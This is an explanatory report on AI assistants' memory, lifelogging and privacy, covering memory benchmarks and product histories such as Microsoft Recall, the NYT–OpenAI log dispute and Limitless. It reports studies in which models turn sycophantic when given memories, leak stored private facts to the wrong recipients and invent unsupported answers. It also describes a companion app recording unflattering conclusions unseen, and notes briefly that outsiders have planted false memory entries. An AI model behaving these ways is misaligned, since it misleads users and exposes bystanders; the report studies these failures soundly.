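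O'Hara's main argument in favor of lifelogging is that it gives people power. Governments, banks and families all keep their own versions of who a person is, and a lifelog gives her evidence she can use to respond. The artist Hasan Elahi, whom the American authorities wrongly suspected of terrorism in 2002, began publishing his movements so that he would always have an alibi. Lifeloggers could also record misconduct by the police or other officials. O'Hara accepts that a lifelog might incriminate its owner, but sees no reason why it should hurt her more often than it helps.

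Much of the disagreement is about who controls the record and how detailed it is, and O'Hara's argument is weaker on both points when applied to an assistant's memory. Jacquemard and colleagues complain that the debate has concentrated on lifelogs held by individuals and neglected those held by companies and governments. Elahi could decide what to publish, but the user of an assistant relies on a company to show her what it has stored. A fuller record may be fairer, but an assistant often reduces a conversation to a sentence such as "Anna slapped Ruth at a party", which is closer to the single photograph than to the lifelog O'Hara had in mind.

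His claim that one more record adds little is also less convincing when applied to an assistant. A security camera films Tom walking past a shop, but an assistant may have his diagnosis because a close friend of his mentioned it. O'Hara's point about evidence still has some force, because a user in a dispute with her landlord could ask the assistant to find every promise he made. She would need the original emails more than the assistant's opinion of them.

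### Protections that stop working

Protections designed for cameras would do little for Tom. A light on a pair of glasses warns people that someone may be filming, but Anna typed her question at home after the dinner, so Tom would have had no warning. Software that blurs his face in a photograph does not hide a sentence about his health. Wang and colleagues found that even for cameras, a warning obvious enough to notice also disrupts the conversation, and schemes that let bystanders refuse to be recorded leave the work to the bystanders.

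The number of messages also used to offer some protection. Nobody was likely to read ten years of Anna's messages to learn about her friends, and a keyword search worked only for someone who knew which word to try. With search by meaning, a jealous partner who picks up her phone could ask which of her friends are ill and get a list she never wrote. Removing names wouldn't necessarily help, because "the tenor in her choir who can't manage stairs" identifies Tom to anyone who knows the choir.

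Automatic expiry is a strong protection if the system erases everything. The Personal Audio Loop kept only the last few minutes of sound. If an assistant deletes a recording just as quickly but first writes a note about its contents, it keeps the part that could embarrass someone. Deletion on request has a further problem, because bystanders rarely ask for it and would first have to know that the system had kept something.

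Tom would be worse off if he had told nobody. Suppose Anna mentions that his hand shakes, and twice asks for restaurants he could enter easily. The assistant might conclude that he has Parkinson's and store that as an inferred memory. If the conclusion is wrong, neither Tom nor Anna is likely to correct it, because neither knows it was stored. Deleting one of Anna's messages may not remove it, because the assistant inferred it from several. Contextual integrity is also harder to apply, because Tom never shared the information in a setting whose norms could still apply when it is passed on.

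An assistant that excludes sensitive subjects, as Claude does by default with health, should not remember the diagnosis. It could still remember that Tom is thinking of leaving his wife, if that falls outside the excluded categories. Iachello's results suggest that such gaps are common, because the legal categories poorly matched what people considered confidential.

Limits on use look more promising, since Iachello's respondents minded replaying most. An assistant could store the diagnosis with a note that Tom had told Anna in private, use it to choose the restaurant, and ask her before putting it in a message to anyone else. The model would have to recognise that Tom had spoken in confidence, which Anna's question might not make obvious. Tom would still depend on Anna to give the right answer, but he accepted that risk when he told her.

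## Tests of AI models that remember their users

In lifelogging studies, people read the records of their own days. With an AI assistant, the model reads the record, and the user usually sees only the model's responses. Researchers can test a model in ways they could never test a person, such as by asking it the same question with and without a record, changing a single entry, or requesting the same reply five times. These tests can measure how accurately a model reports its user's past, whether having the record changes its advice, and what it tells other people about the user. Most of them don't involve real users, though, so they can't show how users would react.

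### Writing a life for a model to remember

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers give to many models. To test memory, they need a long record of a person's life and a reliable list of the facts in it. Few people would share such a record, so researchers have language models write one.

*Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents LifeDialBench, a benchmark for wearable devices that record conversation all day. Half of it follows an invented person for a year. A model expanded an outline of the year into months, weeks, days and conversations, and people checked each stage for contradictions. The other half began with a week of real video that six people recorded from their own point of view. The researchers tried to transcribe the sound, but people spoke too rarely and the software made too many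 mistakes in noisy places, so they had a model write conversations to fit summaries of the video. Real recordings would probably have made the test harder.

The researchers asked the memory software each question at a set point in the year, before giving it any later data. If they had asked all the questions at the end, later events could have revealed some answers. They would also have missed facts that the software had stored and then lost. One system, Mem0, answered some questions correctly at the time but not at the end of the year. Even when the researchers let it retrieve five times as many memories, it scored only 35% on these questions, probably because it had overwritten the facts.

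Zhang (2026), in *Mobile Experiences*, describes MobileMem, a benchmark from the phone maker OPPO and its partners. It covers about a year of notes, calendar entries, bills, voice memos and chats with an assistant, and a model invented the content of these records. Two volunteers gave interviews and let the researchers record which apps they used, but not what they wrote in them.

The table gives the share of questions that four memory systems answered correctly on each test, as marked by another model. The LifeDialBench figures are for the invented year.

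| What the system stores | LifeDialBench | MobileMem |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of the original text (plain retrieval) | 46% | 37% |
| Original text with keywords and tags (A-Mem) | 50% | 78% |
| Summaries (MemOS) | 40% | 74% |
| Short separate facts (Mem0) | 20% | 43% |

The questions differ, so only the order within each column is informative. In LifeDialBench, the systems that kept the original words did best, and Mem0, which compressed the text most, did worst. Zheng and colleagues conclude that plain retrieval beats more elaborate designs, although A-Mem did slightly better with one of the two models they used. In MobileMem, plain retrieval did badly even though it had discarded nothing. Zhang compared what the systems had retrieved and found that plain retrieval often missed the right passage among many similar ones, while A-Mem's keywords helped to tell them apart. Software apparently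 needs both the original words and a good way of finding them, much as MyLifeBits did.

With plain retrieval, the better of the two models tested in LifeDialBench correctly answered 74% of questions about a detail of one event, but only 33% of those that combined several events and 37% of those about when something happened, even though every conversation was timestamped. All four systems became less accurate as the year went on and they stored more, and plain retrieval declined fastest.

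### Missed, outdated and invented facts

The most common error is leaving something out. In the DyadMem test, Tao and colleagues gave 20 models the memories they needed to answer a set of questions, and the models answered 79% to 96% of them correctly. When the models had to build and search their own memory stores, the average fell to 57% for the four proprietary models and 48% for the 16 open ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, fell from 96% to 70%.

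The models left out much of the information when they wrote their stores. A typical store had about 75 entries, compared with 324 in the researchers' reference version. GPT-5.6 Sol captured only 13% of the reference entries but could still answer most of the questions, so some of the missing entries may not matter much. Deleting was a more serious weakness. On average, about four in five of the entries that models chose to delete should have stayed, even when the researchers had given them a correct store to work from.

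Models also fail to delete things they should. For *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026), researchers simulated ten professionals who chatted with an assistant for up to three months. They often changed or withdrew what they had said. Most memory tests give full credit to a reply that contains the right fact, even if it also contains an outdated one. Uddin and colleagues subtract a penalty:

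score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

Here P is the share of the required current facts that the reply includes, and F is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the share of the checked facts that are outdated. Suppose a reply should include four current facts and avoid one outdated fact, so λ is 0.2. If it includes three of the four and repeats the outdated one, it scores 0.75 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.55.

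A-Mem scored 72 out of 100 on recalling facts after a simulated week and 41 after three months. On questions that required combining facts, such as how much of a monthly budget was left, the best memory system scored 30 after a week and 11 after three months. Out of a possible 300 points across all three kinds of question, the six memory systems lost an average of 18 points to outdated facts after a week and about 30 after three months.

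Uddin and colleagues read 75 wrong answers. In 50 of them, including every error on questions that required combining facts, the system had found only some of the facts it needed. Outdated facts caused 16 errors, all in recommendations. For example, one simulated user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels, but the assistant suggested a historical biography. Users can easily miss an outdated preference in a recommendation because they see the book title but not the reason for it.

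Invented answers are mainly a problem when the record contains no answer. MobileMem includes some unanswerable questions, which a system should decline. A-Mem, among the best systems overall, got only about 44% of them right, while LangMem, the worst overall, got 63–76%, depending on the model it ran on. According to Zhang, the better systems often retrieve something loosely related, which the model then treats as evidence that an answer exists. In a version of the test with photos and screenshots, the system with the highest overall score (39%) correctly declined only 7% of the unanswerable questions.

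These scores are only a rough guide to commercial assistants. The researchers tested their own memory procedures or memory software built by others, not the memory features in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Much of the software they tested ran on small or older models. The questions are often deliberately hard, but the simulated users speak in clear sentences and usually say when something has changed. Real people mumble, contradict themselves and drop plans without telling anyone.

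### Advice from a model that knows its user

A model can remember its user accurately and still give worse advice. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, making about 90 requests each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with no history, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile of the student.

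The researchers adapted an earlier test based on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. A judge model checked whether each reply suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Sycophancy was common even when models had no history of the user. In the earlier test, models approved of the user's behaviour in 42% of cases where Reddit's readers condemned it.

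With a memory profile, this kind of agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, it rose by 25% with the full conversations but did not rise significantly with the profile. For GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, it did not change significantly with either, so memory doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic.

Jain and colleagues also gave the models invented conversations that had nothing to do with the student. Agreement still rose by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of Llama's increase may therefore come from having any long conversation in the context, while most of Gemini's seems to depend on what the profile contained. The profile may have had more effect than two weeks of chat on three of the models because, although much shorter, it consists almost entirely of statements about the user.

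The students also rated how closely the models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred political views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. When a model had inferred a student's views correctly, its explanations moved closer to them by between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale, but they didn't when it couldn't infer them. In this case, more accurate memory led to more slanted explanations. A student might want explanations that favor her side, but she would need to know she was getting them.

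The failure rates in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are much higher. Each sample pairs a question with a short list of memories about an invented user. In 200 samples, a stored belief or trait could lead the model to agree with the user when it should be objective. In another 200, the memories came from a part of the user's life unrelated to the question. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97% for sycophancy and 53% for using irrelevant memories. GPT-5.2 did best, with 59% and 4%. Claude Opus 4.5 had 88% and 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro had 100% and 60%.

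The researchers used a search procedure that kept altering the memories and questions until models reliably failed, so these figures don't estimate how often an assistant misbehaves in ordinary use. The researchers also gave each model three attempts at each sample and counted the sample as a failure if any reply was bad. A model that fails 53% of samples by this rule gives a bad reply on between 22% and 53% of attempts. The lower figure applies if every sample is equally risky, since 1 − (1 − 0.22)³ is about 0.53. The higher one applies if a model that fails a sample fails it on every attempt.

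The test is better evidence that memory causes these failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the memories between samples, models brought up irrelevant facts two to twelve times less often. Switching the memories off also substantially reduced sycophancy. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably better.

Models often brought up an irrelevant fact about the user because it shared a phrase or a broad theme with the question. They also applied the user's traits to other people. Memories of education were most often misused in answers to questions about health. For example, a woman who once mentioned failing chemistry might ask how her father's medicine works and get an answer about her difficulties at school. The Remembrance Agent made the same kind of mistake when it matched documents by shared words, but its suggestions were easier to ignore.

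### Facts that reach the wrong person

Models also write to other people on a user's behalf. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models apply contextual integrity when writing these messages. They had a model invent ten people, with an average of 147 stored facts each, and asked models to write on each person's behalf to recipients such as a doctor, a landlord or a loan officer. For example, one man's high blood pressure belongs in a letter to his doctor but not in one to his financial adviser, who needs to know his income.

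The researchers used GPT-5 to label which facts belonged in which message. They had it respond as three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it, and counted only cases where all three labels agreed. The violations are therefore fairly clear-cut, but they depend on GPT-5's labels, which may not match people's own privacy norms.

The researchers ran each task five times and measured the share of facts that a model revealed to someone who shouldn't have them at least once across all tasks and runs. They also measured how many of the necessary facts the messages included.

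| Model | Facts revealed to the wrong recipient | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o revealed the fewest facts to the wrong people, partly because it shared little of anything. But a model could reveal less and still be useful. GPT-5 included almost as many necessary facts as Qwen-3 and revealed barely a third as many to the wrong people.

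The share of facts disclosed grew with use. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running each task five times raised the figure to 25.1%. The share grew because the measure is cumulative, not because the model became less careful. A fact counts as disclosed once it has reached one wrong recipient, so even a small risk per message adds up over dozens of messages.

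Some facts leaked repeatedly across the five runs, while others seldom did. If every fact had been equally likely to leak on each run, about 40% would have leaked at least once (1 − 0.904⁵), but only 25% did. New facts still leaked with each run, so a user who checks one draft can't be sure that the next won't reveal something else. People usually send only one version of a message, so the single-run rate of 9.6% is closer to what recipients would learn, assuming the user never reads a message before it goes out.

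Models usually recognised which area of life was relevant but not which details within it. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users at once, similarly found that agents had much more trouble withholding private facts that seemed relevant to a task than unrelated ones. Tom's illness affects the choice of restaurant, so a model is more likely to mention his illness than his divorce in the invitation.

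In *CI-Work*, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, agents also had violation rates of 16% to 51%, and those that did the work better often disclosed more. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training on harmless material after a model's release can make it worse at identifying which stored facts a task requires.

### What the user said and what the system concluded

CIMemories treats every stored fact as true. Developers decide whether an assistant also stores its own conclusions. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, including four AI companions (chatbots designed as a friend or partner) and four assistants. They did not run the software, so their findings concern what it is set up to do.

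GAIA, one of the assistants, treats only the user's own statements as evidence about her. Its developers excluded the assistant's statements so that its guesses would not be recorded as facts. Miru, a companion, stores the model's impressions of the user, including her emotional triggers and how the relationship is developing. Assistants and companions don't always differ in this way. N.E.K.O, another companion, records users' corrections, and some assistants also keep notes on health and relationships. A user can't tell from a reply whether it draws on something she said or something the system concluded.

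Suppose a woman doesn't open Miru, her companion app, for two weeks because her father is in hospital. Miru's developers instruct its model that a long absence may mean coldness, so the model could record that she is losing interest. When she comes back, it reads its notes before replying and greets her a little warily. She is tired and answers briefly, which the model may take as confirmation. Each later conversation can add another entry that seems to support the mistake.

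This example is hypothetical. These studies support parts of it, but none followed a mistaken conclusion through later conversations. The experiments on advice show that stored traits change what models write, and DyadMem shows that models are bad at deciding what to delete. Feng and colleagues found that some systems read their own notes back into later conversations. Others revise their records of the user while she is away, without telling her. Miru uses her responses to the companion's earlier messages to update its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that would show her the updated record.

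Even if she objected after finding out that the companion had recorded her as cold, the entry might remain stored. Some of the systems keep old entries alongside their replacements, and one removes deleted entries only after a waiting period.

ChatGPT builds its picture of a user from many past chats, so it presumably stores conclusions too. GAIA's rule may not suit every assistant. A tutor that noticed a student always misreads graphs would be more useful than one that remembered only what the student had said about herself. A sensible compromise would be to store each conclusion with its evidence and label it as a guess.

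### What memory is worth and what restraint costs

Models can make good use of memory when it is relevant. PersistBench includes 100 questions that a model could answer well only by using what it knew about the user. Claude Opus 4.5 used all the relevant memories in 98 of them and Gemini 3 Pro in 96. A well-organised memory store also helps over a long period. In MobileMem, a model using the A-Mem memory system answered 78% of the questions correctly, while the same model answered 45% correctly when it had only the part of the raw record that fit in a limited context window.

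Tao and colleagues compared memories of how to work with a particular user, such as a correction she made last month, with general lessons about doing the job. The user-specific memories improved answers for 17 of the 20 models tested, by an average of three to four percentage points. The gain is modest, but the test used questions about past conversations, and the benefit might be larger in a long project where the same correction matters every day.

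Memory should also spare people from repeating themselves, as OpenAI originally promised, but none of these tests measured whether it does. Users would save time when the assistant remembered correctly and lose some when they had to correct it. Researchers could compare these effects by counting how often users repeat themselves and correct the assistant in real conversations with memory on and off.

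People can also value being remembered for its own sake. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. One mentioned in passing to her companion that she regretted not attending a certain school. The companion, which woke on a timer, later looked up the school's website without being asked, and she was "really moved". She was a real user responding to unprompted recall, but she had set up the companion herself and hoped for that kind of attention.

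Most ways of reducing the harm from memory also reduce some of its benefit. Pulipaka and colleagues tried letting a model see only memories whose wording was close enough to the question. At the strictest setting they report, failures from irrelevant facts fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the model failed to make full use of helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. When a second model chose the relevant memories instead, irrelevant facts caused failures in 31% of samples, and failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a user's opinion on a subject is relevant to a question about it.

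Instructions can work somewhat better than a filter. Telling models to ignore memories by default reduced both kinds of harm but also made the memories much less useful. The best compromise came from a program that repeatedly rewrote the instructions based on the models' failures. Its version told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's "subjective beliefs, preferences, or controversial opinions as factual truth". In CIMemories, however, instructions to protect privacy made models share either nearly everything or nearly nothing.

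Training is more promising for limiting disclosure. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that kept violations on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the same small model before training. A low violation rate is useful only if the messages still contain what the recipient needs. The users in CIMemories are also invented, and real users might object to different disclosures.

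Developers can also enforce some limits in ordinary code instead of instructing a model to follow them. Among the projects Feng and colleagues read, N.E.K.O has code that stops it from contacting a user for a while after she says goodbye. GAIA only instructs its model not to repeat offers the user has declined, so the limit fails whenever the model doesn't follow the instruction. Code could also require the user's approval before a stored health fact goes into a message to someone else, but users who had to approve every message might soon stop reading the messages.

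## What happened to products that record everything

The history of commercial products, unlike tests of AI models, can show what happens to a person's record when the company that holds it fails, changes owner or receives a court order. Each case shows that something can happen, but not how often. Failures and lawsuits are also more likely to make the news than a product that people go on using.

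### The Pentagon's LifeLog

In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited researchers to build LifeLog, a system that would record nearly everything about a person and make it searchable. Jacquemard and colleagues quote its aim of capturing "the flow of one person's experience in and interactions with the world". LifeLog resembled MyLifeBits but added location tracking and health sensors. According to a retrospective in Trench Art, researchers who won grants would have had to test the system on themselves during a trip to Washington. Cameras would have filmed them, and software would have indexed their emails, magazines and card payments.

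Supporters of the Pentagon's LifeLog project hoped for a near-perfect digital memory that computerised assistants could draw on, but civil libertarians feared that the government would use the same record to profile people it regarded as enemies (The Kurzweil Library, *Pentagon Kills LifeLog Project*, 2004). DARPA was already in trouble over Total Information Awareness, a programme that searched personal data for signs of terrorism. Congress cancelled that programme in 2003.

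DARPA cancelled LifeLog in late January 2004, according to *LIFELOG DEAD*, a news report published on February 4. The only reason DARPA gave was "a change in priorities". Gordon Bell later said in WHYY's *Facebook, a computing pioneer, a secret government program, and a strange coincidence* that senators had looked at LifeLog and decided that "we can't be doing this surveillance stuff". His account fits the timing, and Jacquemard and colleagues also attribute the cancellation to the privacy controversy. DARPA had dropped the project by the week before Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook on February 4, so the coincidence in WHYY's title, that both happened on the same day, is mistaken.

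LifeLog seems to have ended before it recorded much of anyone's life. Later in 2004, DARPA continued the research in a narrower form with ASSIST, which fitted soldiers with sensors so they could give better reports of what had happened on a mission. Unlike LifeLog, ASSIST had a particular user and use, which is roughly what Sellen and Whittaker later called for in lifelogging generally.

### Lifelogging cameras and Gordon Bell's change of mind

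Companies tried selling lifelogging cameras to the public in the 2010s. By late 2016 two of the best known had failed, as Computerworld reported in a column on the decline of lifelogging. The Autographer, launched in 2012, lasted about two years. The company behind the Narrative Clip, a tiny camera worn clipped to clothing, announced in September 2016 that it would shut down.

The columnist blamed the cameras themselves, saying they were intrusive and inconvenient and that most of their pictures were boring, blurry or unflattering. He cited no sales figures or company accounts, so this is an informed opinion about why the businesses failed. But participants in the SenseCam experiments had similar complaints, and phones by then took much better pictures.

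Narrative stored its customers' pictures in its own cloud service, so when it announced its shutdown, customers still had their cameras but risked losing their archives. A few days later, a group of former employees was trying to save both the camera and the service. A company's backups can protect customers from a broken disk like the one Bell's colleague had, but not from the company running out of money.

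Bell told the same columnist in 2016 that he had given up lifelogging. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, said he had quit too. According to the column, both had realised that recording everything leaves a person with terabytes of data and no fast way to find a fact in them. This explanation for quitting is the most favourable to AI assistants, since they can do the searching. But it may be incomplete, because people also made little use of archives that were easy to search.

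The columnist predicted that lifelogging would return without people deliberately recording their lives. Google already had his photographs, emails and location history, and he expected virtual assistants to learn to find whatever he asked for in them. Ten years later, this looks largely right. Few people wear a camera all day, but many have connected an assistant to their mail and photos.

### Microsoft Recall

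Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for its Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. Recall takes frequent screenshots, which the user can search by describing what she remembers seeing. *Microsoft recall ai explorer windows 11 surface event*, a news report from the launch, describes a searchable timeline of everything a person does on the computer, including transcripts of live meetings. Microsoft had tried a less powerful version in Windows 10 and discontinued it in 2021.

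The first version of Recall saved its data in an unencrypted database, according to the encyclopedia article *Windows Recall*. Storing data on the user's own computer offers little protection if malicious software on that computer can open it. Instead of searching the user's mail, browser and documents separately, a thief could copy one database that also included things the user had never saved, such as a message they had read and closed.

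Microsoft planned to launch Recall on June 18, 2024. On June 7, it promised extra protection in a post titled *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, including "just in time" decryption, which keeps data encrypted until someone needs it. A week later, it postponed the launch and moved Recall into its testing programme for volunteers. In early September, people found that they could uninstall Recall. Microsoft called this a bug, but later that month it announced a redesigned version that people could uninstall.

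Recall's general release came in the spring of 2025, and ITPro's *Third time lucky?* counts it as the third attempt. Microsoft lists the April 2025 Windows update as a requirement. Recall now saves nothing until the user opts in. It encrypts the screenshots on her computer, and she has to identify herself through Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, to see them. Microsoft promises in *Retrace your steps with Recall* that it doesn't receive the screenshots or share them with anyone else.

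These changes answered the objections about theft and about recording people by default, but they did nothing for bystanders. If Anna turns on Recall and Tom sends her a private message, Recall can save a screenshot of it. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from taking screenshots of its chats. The setting is on by default, so Tom gets some protection even if Anna has never thought about it. But the setting is on Anna's computer, and she can presumably turn it off without telling him.

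By early 2026, Microsoft was rethinking Recall and scaling back other AI features in Windows 11, according to Windows Central's *You won*. Huculak (2026) recounts in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that that article's sources thought Recall had failed to deliver what Microsoft intended, and that the company was considering how to develop it further, perhaps under another name. These reports come from unnamed sources, not from an announcement.

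In October 2026 a news site found an unlisted Microsoft app called Context Vault, also known as Project Pantheon. The user saves web pages, files, copied text or recordings herself, then asks an AI model about them. The app takes no automatic screenshots. Microsoft hasn't confirmed that it will release the app or that the app is related to Recall. Early reactions were hostile anyway, and TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* takes its title from one of them.

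Context Vault is more selective, as critics of total capture wanted, but Huculak points out that users have to remember to save whatever they may need later. Total capture was meant to solve that problem, and in the 2007 SenseCam experiment, automatic pictures were also better memory cues than pictures people took themselves. The new app is more private only in some ways, because the tested version can use AI models in the cloud and could let other companies' tools, such as Claude, read what the user has saved.

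### When a deleted chat was not deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and other news organisations are suing too. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which include people's conversations with it, to see whether it was reproducing their journalism. At a hearing in January 2025, they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of this evidence.

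Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the dispute, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them. OpenAI resisted a blanket demand, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still hadn't committed to setting the data aside, and the publishers had suggested in a letter that a significant number of chats had been deleted. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

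A user who deleted a chat would have noticed no difference, because it still disappeared from her account immediately. OpenAI would normally have erased the chat from its systems within 30 days, but after the order it moved deleted chats to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. OpenAI explained this on June 5, more than three weeks after the order, in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

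The preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most software built on OpenAI's models. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their data. A company can keep data beyond the reach of such an order only by never storing it. An assistant with memory can't easily do this, because it has to store data to remember it.

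OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to preserve the logs of accounts linked to websites listed by the publishers. The agreement sets no end date for either commitment.

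The remaining data runs from April to September 2025. It probably starts before the May 13 order because of the 30-day delay in deletion, which meant a chat deleted in mid-April could still have been in OpenAI's systems. Under the agreement, if someone in Chicago and someone in Paris each deleted a chat that June, OpenAI would keep only the one from Chicago. Neither user could have known this from the delete button. OpenAI's policy did mention an exception for legal requirements, but few people read a retention policy before using a chatbot.

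### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was not then giving the preserved chats to the Times or the court. The conversations it did hand over came from an earlier period.

The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's partisan but detailed account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The dispute narrowed to 20 million, which OpenAI chose at random from conversations held between December 2022 and November 2024. The sample excluded business customers' chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. The district court upheld her order on January 5, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, and OpenAI complied.

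In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the same order covered parts of the journal of OpenAI's president. Courts could demand diaries long before chatbots existed, but the president worked for a party to the case. The people in the 20 million chats had nothing to do with it and depended on OpenAI to argue for their privacy.

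The publishers had a reasonable case for seeing the logs. If ChatGPT reproduced their articles, the logs would be the best proof, and only OpenAI had them. OpenAI ran the chats through software meant to remove names and other private details, and gave the publishers' lawyers access under tight controls. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang found the company had failed to show how users' privacy was at risk despite these protections. The protections are probably enough for most chats, which are dull and hard to trace to a person, but they are less reassuring for a long conversation about a small town or a rare illness, which is easier to trace.

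Any particular chat is unlikely to be in the sample, but the chance that at least one of a user's chats is included grows with the number of chats they have. OpenAI had "many, many billions" of stored conversations, according to a statement at the January 2025 hearing. If the sample came from 20 billion, a figure used here only for illustration, each chat had a one in a thousand chance of being selected. Someone with 1,000 chats then had a 63% chance that at least one was included (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

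In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing, over two years, that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI has said it limits sharing of the logs to protect users' privacy (the San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* reports both positions). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that at the start of November the case was still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle all or part of it without a trial.

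Litigants have sought logs from other assistants too. OpenAI notes that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in a different lawsuit, and that Wang took this into account. Ars Technica reported that the publishers asked the court in January 2026 to make Microsoft hand over logs from its assistant, Copilot.

### A memory store as evidence

Anita Allen warned years ago that the state could demand people's lifelogs. In this case private companies demanded chat logs to learn about ChatGPT rather than its users, but a lawyer in a divorce or dismissal case would want to learn about the user. The court orders concerned chat logs, but an assistant's saved memories would probably not be exempt, and a lawyer could read them much more quickly.

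An assistant's stored conclusions would also be worse evidence than the conversations behind them. Suppose a father asks his assistant several times, late at night, how long alcohol stays in the blood, and it stores the conclusion that he drinks when stressed. In a custody dispute, that conclusion could harm him more than the questions themselves, which he might have asked because of a new medicine or a friend. If the assistant had not kept the conversations, he would have to dispute a note he had never seen, with no record of what he had asked to help him correct it.

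Outsiders have also planted false entries in assistants' memories, so a court would need to know where each entry came from and when. This is another reason to store conclusions together with their evidence.

A memory store can also help its user in a dispute, as Kieron O'Hara argued about lifelogs. But the user can't easily rely on the record in court while withholding it from the other side. Deleting the unfavorable parts once a dispute begins may look like destroying evidence, which the publishers accuse OpenAI of doing.

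### Rewind and Limitless after the sale to Meta

Rewind, launched in November 2022, recorded everything its users saw, said or heard on their computers and made it searchable. It ran its language models on the user's computer, according to Sacra's *Why Meta bought Limitless*. In April 2024 the company renamed itself Limitless and moved into hardware with a $99 pendant that recorded and transcribed conversations. Meta bought the company in December 2025.

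Dan Siroker, the chief executive of Limitless, assured users that "your data will remain safe" whether or not they kept using the pendant (quoted in IoT M2M Council's *Meta acquires AI wearables start-up Limitless*). The company also launched a data export tool and let users delete everything in the app. It gave existing customers its most generous subscription for free.

Within two weeks, Limitless stopped selling the pendant and promised to support existing ones for "at least another year", TechInformed reports. That minimum ends about now, in December 2026. Limitless also withdrew from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, China and several other countries, where customers had until December 19, 2025 to export their data. A user's comment on AlternativeTo's *Limitless AI* page, which appears to repeat the company's notice, says Limitless would then permanently delete their accounts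 and everything in them.

Someone in Berlin who missed the notice could therefore have lost her whole archive while the promise of safety technically held, since nobody can misuse a deleted record. Quick deletion is good for users who want privacy, but it would leave a user who had stopped remembering her meetings because the pendant recorded them in much the same position as Kelly and Risko's participants when the researchers took away their lists.

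Users had to accept a new privacy policy and terms of service or leave. Friends and colleagues whose voices were in the same recordings didn't have that choice, because they had made no agreement with either company and had no account to delete. Someone who hadn't minded a start-up storing a lunch conversation might feel differently about Meta storing it.

Rewind's users had less reason to worry about their data reaching the new owner, because the product ran on their own computers. But the software still depended on the company, and an update disabled all its screen and audio capture from December 19, according to Neowin's *Meta acquires AI startup Limitless, ending sales of its Pendant wearable*. A local archive protects users from some consequences of a sale, but they can still lose the program that adds to the archive and searches it.

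Sacra reports that the Limitless team joined Reality Labs, the part of Meta that works on wearables such as its camera glasses, so Meta doesn't seem to have bought the company for its archives. Still, most people who bought a Limitless pendant in 2024 would not have predicted that Meta would be in charge of their recordings by the end of 2025.

### Selling memory and leaving it behind

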